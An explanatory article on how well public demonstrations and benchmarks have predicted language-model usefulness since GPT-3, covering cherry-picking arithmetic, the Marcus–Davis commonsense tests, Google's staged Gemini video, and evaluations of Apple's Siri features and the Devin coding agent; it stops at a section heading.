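# Forecasting What Language Models Will Soon Do: Demonstrations, Benchmarks and the Record of Predictions Since 2020

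## What is being forecast and from what evidence

Language-model forecasting means predicting what programs such as ChatGPT and Claude will be able to do, and how soon people will get practical use from them. It became common after May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, a model that could write passable news articles and do three-digit sums after seeing a few examples. Since then, researchers, company leaders and enthusiasts have said that such models were a few years or a few months from being useful at work, while sceptics have said they would fall short. Both sides have argued from demonstrations, in which a model is shown doing a task in public, and from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

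### Language models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this a few thousand times produces an essay or a computer program. The probabilities depend on numbers inside the model called parameters. Developers train the model by running it over a huge body of text and adjusting the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same type.

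A prompt is the text that goes into the model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines prompting as wording that text so that the model does the task the user wants. Often a plain instruction is enough. In few-shot prompting, the user puts some solved examples first. To get a translation, the user might write ten English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then an eleventh English sentence. The most likely continuation is the French translation of that sentence. Prompting does not change the model's parameters.

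In the few-shot setting, Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples. Its score on TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) described prompts without examples that did as well as the few-shot format or better. So when a model fails at a task, it might have succeeded with a different prompt.

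A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model, but they differ in who acts on the output. A chatbot's user reads the reply and decides what to do about it. In an agent, the model also writes commands, and the surrounding software carries them out by, for example, opening a file, running code or clicking a button. The software then adds the result to the prompt and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished or somebody stops it. InfoQ (2026), a news site for programmers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way when it fills in forms, updates customer records or installs and tests software. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes engineering work that went on for days in the company's own tests, with one agent coordinating hundreds of others.

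### The models, from 2020 to late 2026

These are the releases that come up most often in forecasts and in arguments about them.

- May 2020: OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT, a chatbot, to the public.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.
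- January and February 2025: OpenAI releases Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Anthropic releases Claude Code, an agent for programming.
- August to December 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5 and then two updates, the second of which, GPT-5.2, came less than a month after the first, as Fortune (2025) noted.
- April to June 2026: Anthropic gives a small number of organisations Claude Mythos Preview. It releases Claude Fable 5, a version for general use, on 9 June, the date in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
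- September and October 2026: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Google follows on 13 October with the model that Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, introduced.
- November 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

No single benchmark covers the whole list. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it found that on most tests where GPT-3 had a meaningful score, later models were close to 100% before GPT-5 came out. It therefore compared GPT-3 with GPT-4 on one set of tests and GPT-4 with GPT-5 on another, each made up of tests that were prominent at the time. It also pointed to a longer-running measure, the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's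 time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Models are also nearing the maximum score on newer tests, with OpenAI reporting that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

The gaps between releases have also shrunk. GPT-4 came out almost three years after the GPT-3 paper, while GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Careful studies of a model now often appear after its successor does, which makes them harder to use for forecasting.

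### Four events behind one prediction

The prediction that language models will soon fix software bugs could mean that a model will fix a real bug once, or that it will reliably fix the bugs people actually have. A manager may care only whether the fixes are worth paying for after somebody has checked them, while an investor may mean that programmers everywhere will hand their bugs to a model. People often confuse these four events, and a forecast can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

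*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects. The reports average 195 words, and the projects average about 438,000 lines of code in some 3,000 files. The programmers who originally dealt with the reports changed about 33 lines for each, so much of the work is finding which lines to change. *SWE-bench* graded a model's fix by running the project's own tests on the altered code. The fix had to pass at least one test that had failed before, and typically another 51 tests checked that it had broken nothing else.

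The best model in October 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45. A demonstration of any of those 45 would have shown a program repairing a large piece of real software, but a programmer who gave it bugs as they came in would have seen about one success in fifty tries. Some of the failure was due to the simple search program that chose which files went into the prompt. At one setting, it missed every relevant file in almost half of the cases. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly the files that the human programmers had edited, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

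Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats a task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in two benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. The tasks were web research and airline customer service, so applying the result to fixing bugs takes some inference, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same for any task. If an agent fixes a certain bug on 70% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts works is 1 − 0.3⁵, or more than 99%. The chance that all five work is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A company promoting the agent can quote something like the higher figure, but the lower one is more relevant to a customer who depends on the agent.

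The researchers measure this kind of consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeed, and average it over tasks. The 70% agent scores 0.16, and an agent that succeeds on half its runs of each task scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does an agent that always fails, so the score means little without the success rate.

Suppose a programmer can fix a bug by hand at cost *w*, or have a model try first. Running the model costs *c*, reviewing its fix costs *r*, and the chance that the fix is good is *p*. If a bad fix sends the programmer back to the start, the model saves money on average when *p* × *w* is larger than *c* + *r*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives values for *p* and *c* on CursorBench 3.2, a coding test from the maker of a programming tool. Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23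 a task, and Claude Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32.

This example assumes that doing such a task by hand takes an hour and costs $80, a figure chosen only for illustration, and it treats the score as *p*. Opus 5 then saves money if the review takes less than about 36 minutes, and Fable 5 if it takes less than about 29. Fable 5 is therefore the worse buy, despite its slightly better score. The calculation overstates the savings from both models because it assumes that the reviewer catches every bad fix.

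Companies have begun to publish figures that bear directly on this. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a news summary of Google's own post, reports that Google's software engineers submitted over 35% more code through agents when they used the model, and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. Google sells the model, and submitting more code does not necessarily save time. The drop in undone changes is more interesting because it at least relates to the quality of the code.

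People can adopt a system widely before it is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread while still unreliable because a programmer reads each suggestion before it takes effect. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable to run unsupervised. The four events therefore have no fixed order, and forecasters are wrong to assume that nobody will use these systems until they stop making mistakes.

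A model can't be widely used until people have access to it. From early April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could do things that few people outside Anthropic saw, because the company kept its distribution "strictly limited", as *Behold Mythos!* put it, until the public version arrived in June. Even then, what people could use kept changing. Anthropic interrupted access to Fable 5, then restored it with a new security filter that sent some harmless debugging requests to an older, weaker model. When Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks, retested the model, its score on software tasks had dropped by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Someone fixing an ordinary bug during that period might have got a weaker model than the one tested in June.

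The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, put the number of people who use such systems at almost a billion. That figure covers every purpose, from homework to law, so it gives very little information about bugs.

### Demonstrations and benchmarks

A demonstration is strong evidence that a model did a task once. How much more it shows depends on how the presenter chose the example, which the audience seldom knows. The programmer Simon Willison gives new models the same request, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and publishes the results. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) shows twelve of these drawings side by side, from four models at three levels of effort. The fixed prompt makes this more like a test than most demonstrations are, but there is no scoring rule, so two people can disagree about which model did best.

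A benchmark settles that disagreement by giving every model the same tasks and scoring the results by a fixed rule. People can then plot the scores and extend the trend. But the scores reflect only what the rule checks. The SWE-bench tests, for example, check whether a fix works, and a fix may work and still be one that no maintainer of the project would want.

One announcement can contain both demonstrations and benchmark results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with demonstrations in which the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Further down, it reports scores on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and its predecessor,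 Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. By this measure, the model still falls short on more than half of the projects, but the score more than doubled in one release. A forecaster who read only about the demonstrations might start instead from the conclusion that the model can do an engineer's job.

People who then use the model provide another kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding work at lower cost. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that despite impressive benchmark results, early testers complained of unproductive loops and of tasks that the models abandoned too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, though it accepted that there was room to do better. If OpenAI is right, part of the mismatch between benchmark results and testers' experience came from testing a slightly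 older version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless treats such mismatches as a general pattern, an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be.

That criticism applies to benchmarks, and it leaves open whether demonstrations do any better. A striking demonstration could mislead people more than a score does, but it could also give early notice of an ability that no existing benchmark covers. We can therefore use the record since 2020 to examine two questions. The first is whether striking demonstrations or systematic scores have been the better guide to what would be useful a few months or a couple of years later. The second is whether the predictions that missed mostly put events too early or too late. The answer to the second may well depend on the event, since a person can predict too late a date for a model's first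 bug fix and too early a date for the service's first paying customer.

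## What a single demonstration shows about a model's general ability

In the summer of 2020 the programmer Sharif Shameem asked GPT-3 for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number on it, and GPT-3 wrote the web-page code for them. Demonstrations like this one spread quickly online. Mind Matters' *GPT-3 Is “Mindblowing” If You Don’t Question It Too Closely* quotes a news report that some people already saw the model as a threat to industry. Getting from five buttons to a conclusion of that size takes four premises:

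1. The output is real. The model wrote it, and nobody rewrote it afterwards.
2. The presenter did not pick it from many attempts or help the model along.
3. The task is typical of its kind, so success on it predicts success on similar tasks.
4. A system that does this can do what a person who does it can do.

### Whether the output is real

Outsiders can check whether a demonstration is genuine only if they can use the model themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who headed a Google AI group in Seattle, published impressive conversations with LaMDA, a chatbot that outsiders could not try. The statistics blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raises the suspicion of special training and heavy editing, and reports two unanswered requests to Google for unedited output. The conversations may have been genuine, but readers could not tell.

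The same post repeated a more serious charge against OpenAI, that its contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. The charge, made by the economist Gary Smith, turned out to be wrong. In January 2022 Smith had asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The answers contradicted each other, and one included a question about whether he had a TV. In March he asked twice more and got the same sensible answer both times. Other silly answers seemed to improve overnight. OpenAI had mentioned a team of about 40 contractors, and Smith concluded that they were making the corrections.

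OpenAI denied hiring people to edit answers, and Smith accepted the correction. The contractors had produced examples for training a newer version of the model. The overnight improvements could have happened without any change to the model, because the software picks at random among likely tokens and can answer the same question badly one day and well the next. When one reader asked several times whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, some answers recommended the match and one allowed either.

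The best defence of this premise is that faking output is hard to sustain once the public can use the model. By 2022 anyone could send GPT-3 a question, which is partly why Smith's mistake was discovered so quickly. When only the developer can run a model, the audience has to trust that the output is real.

### Picking from many attempts

Enthusiasts chose which of GPT-3's poems and stories to share, and a few said what fraction they kept. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who compiled a very long page of GPT-3 samples, had read 50 to 100 poems from GPT-2, the previous model, for each one worth keeping. With GPT-3 and a well-tuned prompt, about one in five was good enough, or perhaps one in three. Others were less precise. One enthusiast quoted in *A one-question Turing test for GPT-3* had never seen the model fail to give a really good answer to a clever prompt, "in its top 10 answers,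 anyway". A model that gives a really good answer only one time in five would produce at least one in ten attempts 89% of the time.

With enough attempts, even a very poor model can produce a good demonstration. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, and a presenter runs it 50 times to get one success to show. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A model that succeeds on 95% of attempts would produce one practically every time, and the audience would see the same thing from either model.

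Bayes' rule gives the size of the update a viewer should make. It weighs each explanation by how probable that explanation made the evidence. Take a viewer who starts with a 20% belief that the model is reliable, meaning that it succeeds 95% of the time, and an 80% belief that it is unreliable and succeeds 5% of the time. If the presenter made a single attempt and it worked, the belief that the model is reliable becomes

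(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 ÷ 0.23, or about 83%.

If the presenter picked the success from 50 attempts, 0.95 becomes almost exactly 1 and 0.05 becomes 0.92:

(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.92), or about 21%.

A viewer learns almost nothing about a model's general ability from a single success picked out of many attempts. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A failure published by a critic who ran the model many times is equally uninformative, because a model that succeeds 95% of the time has the same chance of failing at least once in 50.

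| Attempts to pick from | Belief that the model is reliable after a success | Belief that the model is reliable after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 1% |
| 5 | 52% | 5% |
| 10 | 38% | 9% |
| 50 | 21% | 19% |

Viewers seldom know which row applies. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the presenter made one attempt or picked from 50 should arrive at a probability of about 33%, so even a suspicion of selection removes most of a demonstration's value as evidence. The presenter can easily fix this by reporting how many attempts worked. Either two in 50 or 47 in 50 would nearly settle the question.

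Cherry-picking a demonstration is less misleading when the task is nearly impossible to do by luck. A system that strings words together at random won't produce a long working program even in 50 million tries. So even a carefully picked success shows that the model can sometimes do the task, provided it didn't copy the program from its training data. It doesn't show whether the model succeeds usually or only one time in twenty, which would matter to a customer.

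For some uses, picking the best of several outputs is part of the job. A poet who reads five drafts and keeps one has a poem after a few minutes of reading. The change in the rate at which Gwern picked poems, from one in 50 or more to about one in five, was better evidence of progress than any of the poems. But the rate was one person's impression, and the one in five applied only after Gwern had worked on the prompt and doesn't count the attempts made while looking for a good one.

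That work on the prompt also helps the model, and it can be hard to say where the person's contribution stops. According to Gwern, the web-page code GPT-3 wrote for Shameem often ran unchanged, but some of it needed small repairs. A programmer would make such repairs without thinking, while someone who can't program would have been left with a broken page.

### Whether the task is typical, and whether a model is like a person

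In July 2020, the software engineer Kevin Lacker looked for the limits of GPT-3's ability to answer questions. For *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker used a prompt suggested by OpenAI, which contained five ordinary questions with correct answers, and added new questions. GPT-3 correctly named the chess champion whom Capablanca beat for the title and gave the right number of eyes for a giraffe. It got four out of five weight comparisons right, but said a pencil was heavier than a toaster. It also answered that the sun has one eye and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

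Lacker guessed that some web page discusses a giraffe's eyes, while probably none compares toasters with pencils. If that is right, an impressive answer about chess history is typical only of the model's answers to questions that people have written about. The person asking may not be able to tell which questions those are, since the giraffe and toaster questions both look trivial.

Enthusiasts reasonably pointed to the variety of things GPT-3 could do, which is probably the best argument for taking demonstrations seriously. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* urged people to read the samples because standard benchmarks missed so much of what the model could do. The samples included parodies, summaries of legal text, spreadsheet entries and JavaScript tutorials that mostly worked. One success might be a fluke of the training data, but dozens of successes on unrelated tasks are harder to explain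 that way. The argument had some force in 2020, but it is weaker than it looks because people picked the tasks as well as the outputs, and the collections left out demonstrations that people tried and abandoned.

Even varied demonstrations don't show that a model has the other abilities we would expect of a person who did the same tasks. Lacker asked GPT-3 for one line of Ruby code to reverse a list, and the line was correct. But when Lacker gave it a list of eight numbers to reverse, it put them in the wrong order. It could also write code to count the X's in a list, but it counted two in a list of numbers that had none. A programmer who could write that code could certainly do both tasks by hand.

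People who are good at one task are usually good at related ones, so an employer can learn a lot from one good piece of work. A model trained to predict text may not have skills that go together in the same way. Gwern observed that GPT-3 was good at satire and poetry, which adults find difficult, but poor at common sense that people find effortless after childhood.

A single demonstration is better evidence that a model can do similar tasks than that it has general ability. A model that writes a good parody of Harry Potter must be able to keep up a style for several paragraphs, so it can probably parody something else. The inference gets riskier as the new task demands more that the old one did not. For practical purposes, a model may not need every related ability. Someone who wants a line of Ruby that reverses a list, for example, does not need a model that can also reverse lists without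 code.

### What a failure shows

Sceptics soon began using Lacker's questions as evidence against GPT-3. In the discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, Gwern complained that critics liked sharing bad samples even more than enthusiasts liked sharing good ones, and that people kept linking to Lacker's post as proof of GPT-3's stupidity. But Lacker says in the post that a different prompt can change the model's behaviour drastically, and links to prompts that fix some of the failures.

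Gwern wrote that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". This reflects Gwern's experience with GPT-3. According to a July 2020 tweet preserved in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, Gwern nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked when the model failed at something. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot would require trying every prompt and every setting. Gwern compares this to an IQ test, on which a child is unlikely to get a high score by accident but can easily get a low one by being angry or bored.

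A model's settings can make a failure look much more conclusive than it is. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. At zero it always picks the most likely one, so a prompt that produces a wrong answer will produce it every time, and running it 50 times gives no more evidence than running it once. Gwern pointed out that the same model might almost always get the answer right if the user raised the temperature, generated several answers and ranked them.

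Sampling can make it likely that a model lacks an ability, though it can't prove it. If a model had an ability that one reasonable prompt in ten would bring out, the chance that 30 independently chosen prompts would all miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) took roughly this approach. The researchers gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 questions from an earlier study of how people understand the words "mop", "pencil" and "whistle", and checked whether the models gave weight to the same factors as people did. GPT-3 did not, even when the researchers varied the experiment in several ways to rule out a false negative. GPT-4 matched people very well on the plain version. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-3 lacked something, and much better evidence than a single silly answer would be.

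Gwern's principle helps in judging what a model can do, but not whether it is useful in practice. *Misc. GPT-3 Information* notes for users that GPT-3 might well do a task with a different prompt, but that finding that prompt could take longer than doing the task by hand. The bug-fixing calculation in the previous section would also have to include the hours spent on the prompt. A long search is worthwhile for a company that will reuse the prompt a million times, but not for someone with one letter to write.

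A prompt that fixes one failure can cause others. Some users had reported that GPT-3 could spot nonsense questions if the prompt told it to answer them with "yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that the model was actually separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added three worked examples and the option of answering "I don't know", and then asked some odd but meaningful questions. GPT-3 labelled as nonsense a question about whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It said it did not know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the questions it answered, it got five right and two wrong. Davis judged that it did better than chance in a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable". The enthusiasts were right that the ability existed in some form, but it was too unreliable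 to build a product on.

### The Marcus and Davis test set

Two years earlier, Davis had written the best-known attack on GPT-3 with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, presented six prompts with GPT-3's continuations. In one, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 adds that the person is now dead. In another, a dining table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 has the host cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's trousers are stained, and GPT-3 has the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis accepted that the model was fluent and might have commercial uses, but concluded that "you can never really trust what it says".

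In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published all their results, which few enthusiasts did. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. They listed 157 runs, most of them the same prompts at two different settings. They graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They explained that they had designed the prompts to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of them.

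Critics focused on the missing prompts. No one knows how many successes went unrecorded, and there could have been a hundred for every failure on the list. A tester could collect 80 failures by writing 90 prompts or 5,000, but the models tested in the two cases would be very different. If AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had behaved identically, the filter would have left only failures. GPT-3 still succeeded on 71 runs, which suggests that the result depended heavily on settings and chance.

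The article involved a further round of selection. GPT-3 had succeeded on at least two of its six prompts at the other setting. In one of those successes, as graded by Marcus and Davis, the host took the table apart to get it through the doorway. Another prompt has someone stir lemonade with a cigarette, which "turned out to be a bad idea". The article printed a continuation that changed the subject to the Cremation Association of North America. In the other run, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which was a good answer. Readers could find these successes only by following the link to the full list.

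Critics also objected to the grading, and they have a good case. In one prompt, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the story was already strange, and it is not obvious what a correct continuation would have been. The grape-juice answer, which GPT-3 got wrong at both settings, is harder to excuse, though the prompt does read like the start of a story about a poisoning.

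Marcus and Davis expected people to reply that a better prompt would fix the failures, and they supplied one themselves. It turned the grape-juice story into a question with two options, a dangerous mixture or a safe one, and GPT-3 correctly chose the safe one. Their defence, which doesn't depend on the totals, was that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Somebody who tries several wordings and stops at the correct answer must already have known that answer. Their example is also weak evidence of ability, because a random guess between two options would be right half the time. One such success would raise the 20% belief in the earlier example only to about 32%.

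In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus wrote that about 150 borrowed trials had allowed him and Davis to form only "a pretty good hunch" about kinds of failure. He was interested in whether failures of physical or social reasoning kept turning up, whatever the exact words of the prompt. This is a fair standard for deciding whether to trust a model, because a few bad failures on ordinary questions are enough to show that nobody should take its advice unchecked. But Marcus and Davis had also written that GPT-3 had no sense at all of how words relate to the world. Prompts chosen to produce failures can't establish that, just as poems chosen by enthusiasts can't establish that GPT-3 understood poetry.

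### Later models on the same prompts

In June 2022 Scott Alexander took prompts that Marcus had published as failures and ran them on a newer version of GPT-3. His Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* began with nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. The new model got between five and seven of them right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. It also got four of the six failures in the Technology Review article right, and Alexander gave it half a mark for the lawyer prompt, where it now warned the lawyer that a bathing suit was not normal dress for court. Alexander concluded that anyone who dislikes an AI's performance should wait a year or two.

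In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran 80 of their 2020 prompts on a newer version of the model, including some that the old version had passed. Successes rose from 45% to 50%, and failures fell from 45% to 40%. With so few prompts, a gain of five points could easily be chance. The new answers were less bizarre, but some were wrong where the old ones had been right. For example, GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on a log in 2020 after two of six left and three joined, but counted five in 2022.

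They also found a flaw in Alexander's method. He retested only old failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Such a retest would show some improvement even if the model had not changed, because some prompts that got bad answers the first time would get good ones the second, as with Smith and the stairs. Alexander got a clearly correct answer to the grape-juice prompt, but when Davis and Marcus ran it again, they got an answer they graded as flawed.

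The argument about the 2022 model was therefore fairly even, but in March 2023 GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post correctly, as *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported. By then the prompts were famous, and some commenters suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on them. In *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, Marcus objected that nobody outside OpenAI could explain the model's successes or predict its errors, because the training data was secret.

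Contamination probably does not explain the result, though it is a real possibility. The web pages that discussed these prompts mostly printed GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying them would not have helped. When one commenter reworded a couple of the prompts, GPT-4 did just as well. That is a tiny check, but the study of mops, pencils and whistles, which used different questions and a proper comparison with people, also found a large difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Rerunning the full set of 2020 prompts might have settled the matter, but Davis had moved on to mathematics, verse and pictures, and *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists no rerun between June 2022 and July 2025.

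Alexander disagreed with Marcus's larger view but did not claim that the 2022 retest refuted it. His Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* first argues that the failures were no evidence for that view, whether or not it was right, and then takes up the wider disagreement. The first point is the useful one for forecasting. Marcus and Davis's examples gave buyers in 2020 a fair warning about the model then on offer, but they were a poor guide to what models would still get wrong three years later.

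People still write questions that are easy for humans and hard for models, and the better sets now fix the number of attempts and include a human score for comparison. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, averages five runs for each model. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7% on it. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%.

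## Public demonstrations that were later tested

Journalists, engineers and mathematicians later tested several famous demonstrations. Nobody has a representative sample of demonstrations, and people mostly test those that are famous or look suspicious, so these cases can't show what share mislead. But they show several ways that demonstrations can mislead. Google staged a video of its Gemini model. Apple and Cognition, a start-up, showed real software doing things it could do only some of the time. An OpenAI executive presented a useful literature search as a set of new mathematical results. The GPT-3 web-page demonstrations of 2020 were mostly sound, but the products they suggested took years to arrive.

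### Staged: Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, a model that takes pictures as well as text, with a video in which someone draws, gestures and talks to it. A synthetic voice seems to answer immediately, commenting on a drawing as the artist adds each line and explaining a trick that makes a coin disappear. Google told viewers in a footnote that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers.

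Google's staff made the video by giving Gemini still frames and typed prompts, and Gemini replied in text. Google did not tell viewers that the model had received no speech or moving pictures. Deseret News (2023) reported that Google confirmed the method when the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked about it. Google also explained it in *How it's Made* (2023), a post for software developers. According to *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, a newsletter article, the video also left out some of the prompts. Those prompts could have contained hints, so viewers could not tell how much Gemini had worked out without help.

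Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, nevertheless called the video "completely real" at a conference covered by Fortune (2023), arguing that the prompts and responses were real. Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the Gemini project, said the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". He also got similar output from pictures and typed prompts, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). His results support the claim that Gemini could interpret pictures, but they don't show that it could hold the live conversation that made the video so striking.

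### Selected: Siri and Devin

At its developers' conference in June 2024, Apple showed a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could answer questions using the owner's messages and emails, and promised it within the coming year. In March 2025 the company admitted that the work was taking longer than expected. Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) pointed out that the features were missing even from the test versions Apple gives to software developers, so outsiders could not try them.

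Some people suspected that Apple had faked the demonstration, but Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told an interviewer that the company had filmed "real working software", according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025). His account is consistent with a leak from an internal Apple meeting, where a manager told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time (reported by the journalist Mark Gurman and quoted in Willison, 2025). A request that works two-thirds of the time can be filmed successfully in one and a half takes on average, but an owner who made five such requests a day would see one or two failures daily.

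Apple needed more than refinements to turn what it had shown into a dependable product. Federighi told interviewers that the company had spent months improving its first design before deciding it was too limited, according to heise online's *Apple software boss*. Apple then committed to a second version. Even a viewer who believed everything in the 2024 film was real could have badly misjudged the release date.

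Cognition put Devin, its coding agent, on sale while the software still failed most of the time. In March 2024, Wu (2024) introduced Devin in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, with short videos of it fixing bugs, building a website and training a model. Wu also claimed that Devin could do real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, but did not say how many jobs it had tried or how long they took. At first, only a few selected users had access.

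A programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs examined the Upwork video. The customer wanted instructions for running a computer-vision model on Amazon's servers, but Devin wrote and debugged code instead. One of the errors it fixed was in a file Devin had created. The job took Devin many hours, according to 80 Level, a news site for game developers, while the programmer answered the customer's question in about 30 minutes.

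Answer.AI, a small research company, ran a better test. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports the results of 20 tasks. Devin did very well on the first two. It moved data from a note-taking program into a spreadsheet with only a few minutes of human help, and it built a planet tracker for a user who gave all the instructions by phone. The team could have published a demonstration as impressive as Cognition's from these two tasks alone. Of the other 18, one succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive.

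Devin spent more than a day trying to do something that a web-hosting service does not allow. One team member spent several hours working through its attempts at another feature, then gave up and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, so they could not give Devin only the easy ones. *Testing Devin* (2024), by a programmer at Liquid AI, reported ten more tasks at a cost of $212. Devin fully succeeded at only the simplest one.

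Across the two trials, Devin completed four of 30 tasks, or 13%. Wu's announcement had reported that Devin solved 13.86% of a random quarter of the problems in SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports and feature requests. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and Cognition had had nine months to improve Devin. Even so, buyers could have learned from the score, but not from the videos, to expect Devin to fail about six times out of seven. The score was also a large advance, seven times the previous record of 1.96%.

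Devin got much better. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,252 of Devin's pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's owners can merge or reject. The owners merged 61.6% of them, and the rate rose from roughly 60% to 80% between December 2024 and July 2025. The merge rate for bug fixes was 45.6%, against 83% for OpenAI's Codex. These rates are not comparable with the 13% because the study covered only closed pull requests on which someone had commented, and because users had probably learned what to ask Devin for.

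Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reported a larger rise from a much lower starting point, with 67% of Devin's pull requests merged, up from 34% a year earlier. It also described a more modest product than the "first AI software engineer" of 2024. Devin was good at clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, but it could not complete an ambiguous project without help. Customers evidently found it worth paying for, as Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reported that the company's annualized revenue had reached $492 million by May 2026, although that includes its other products.

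### Real and early: web pages from GPT-3

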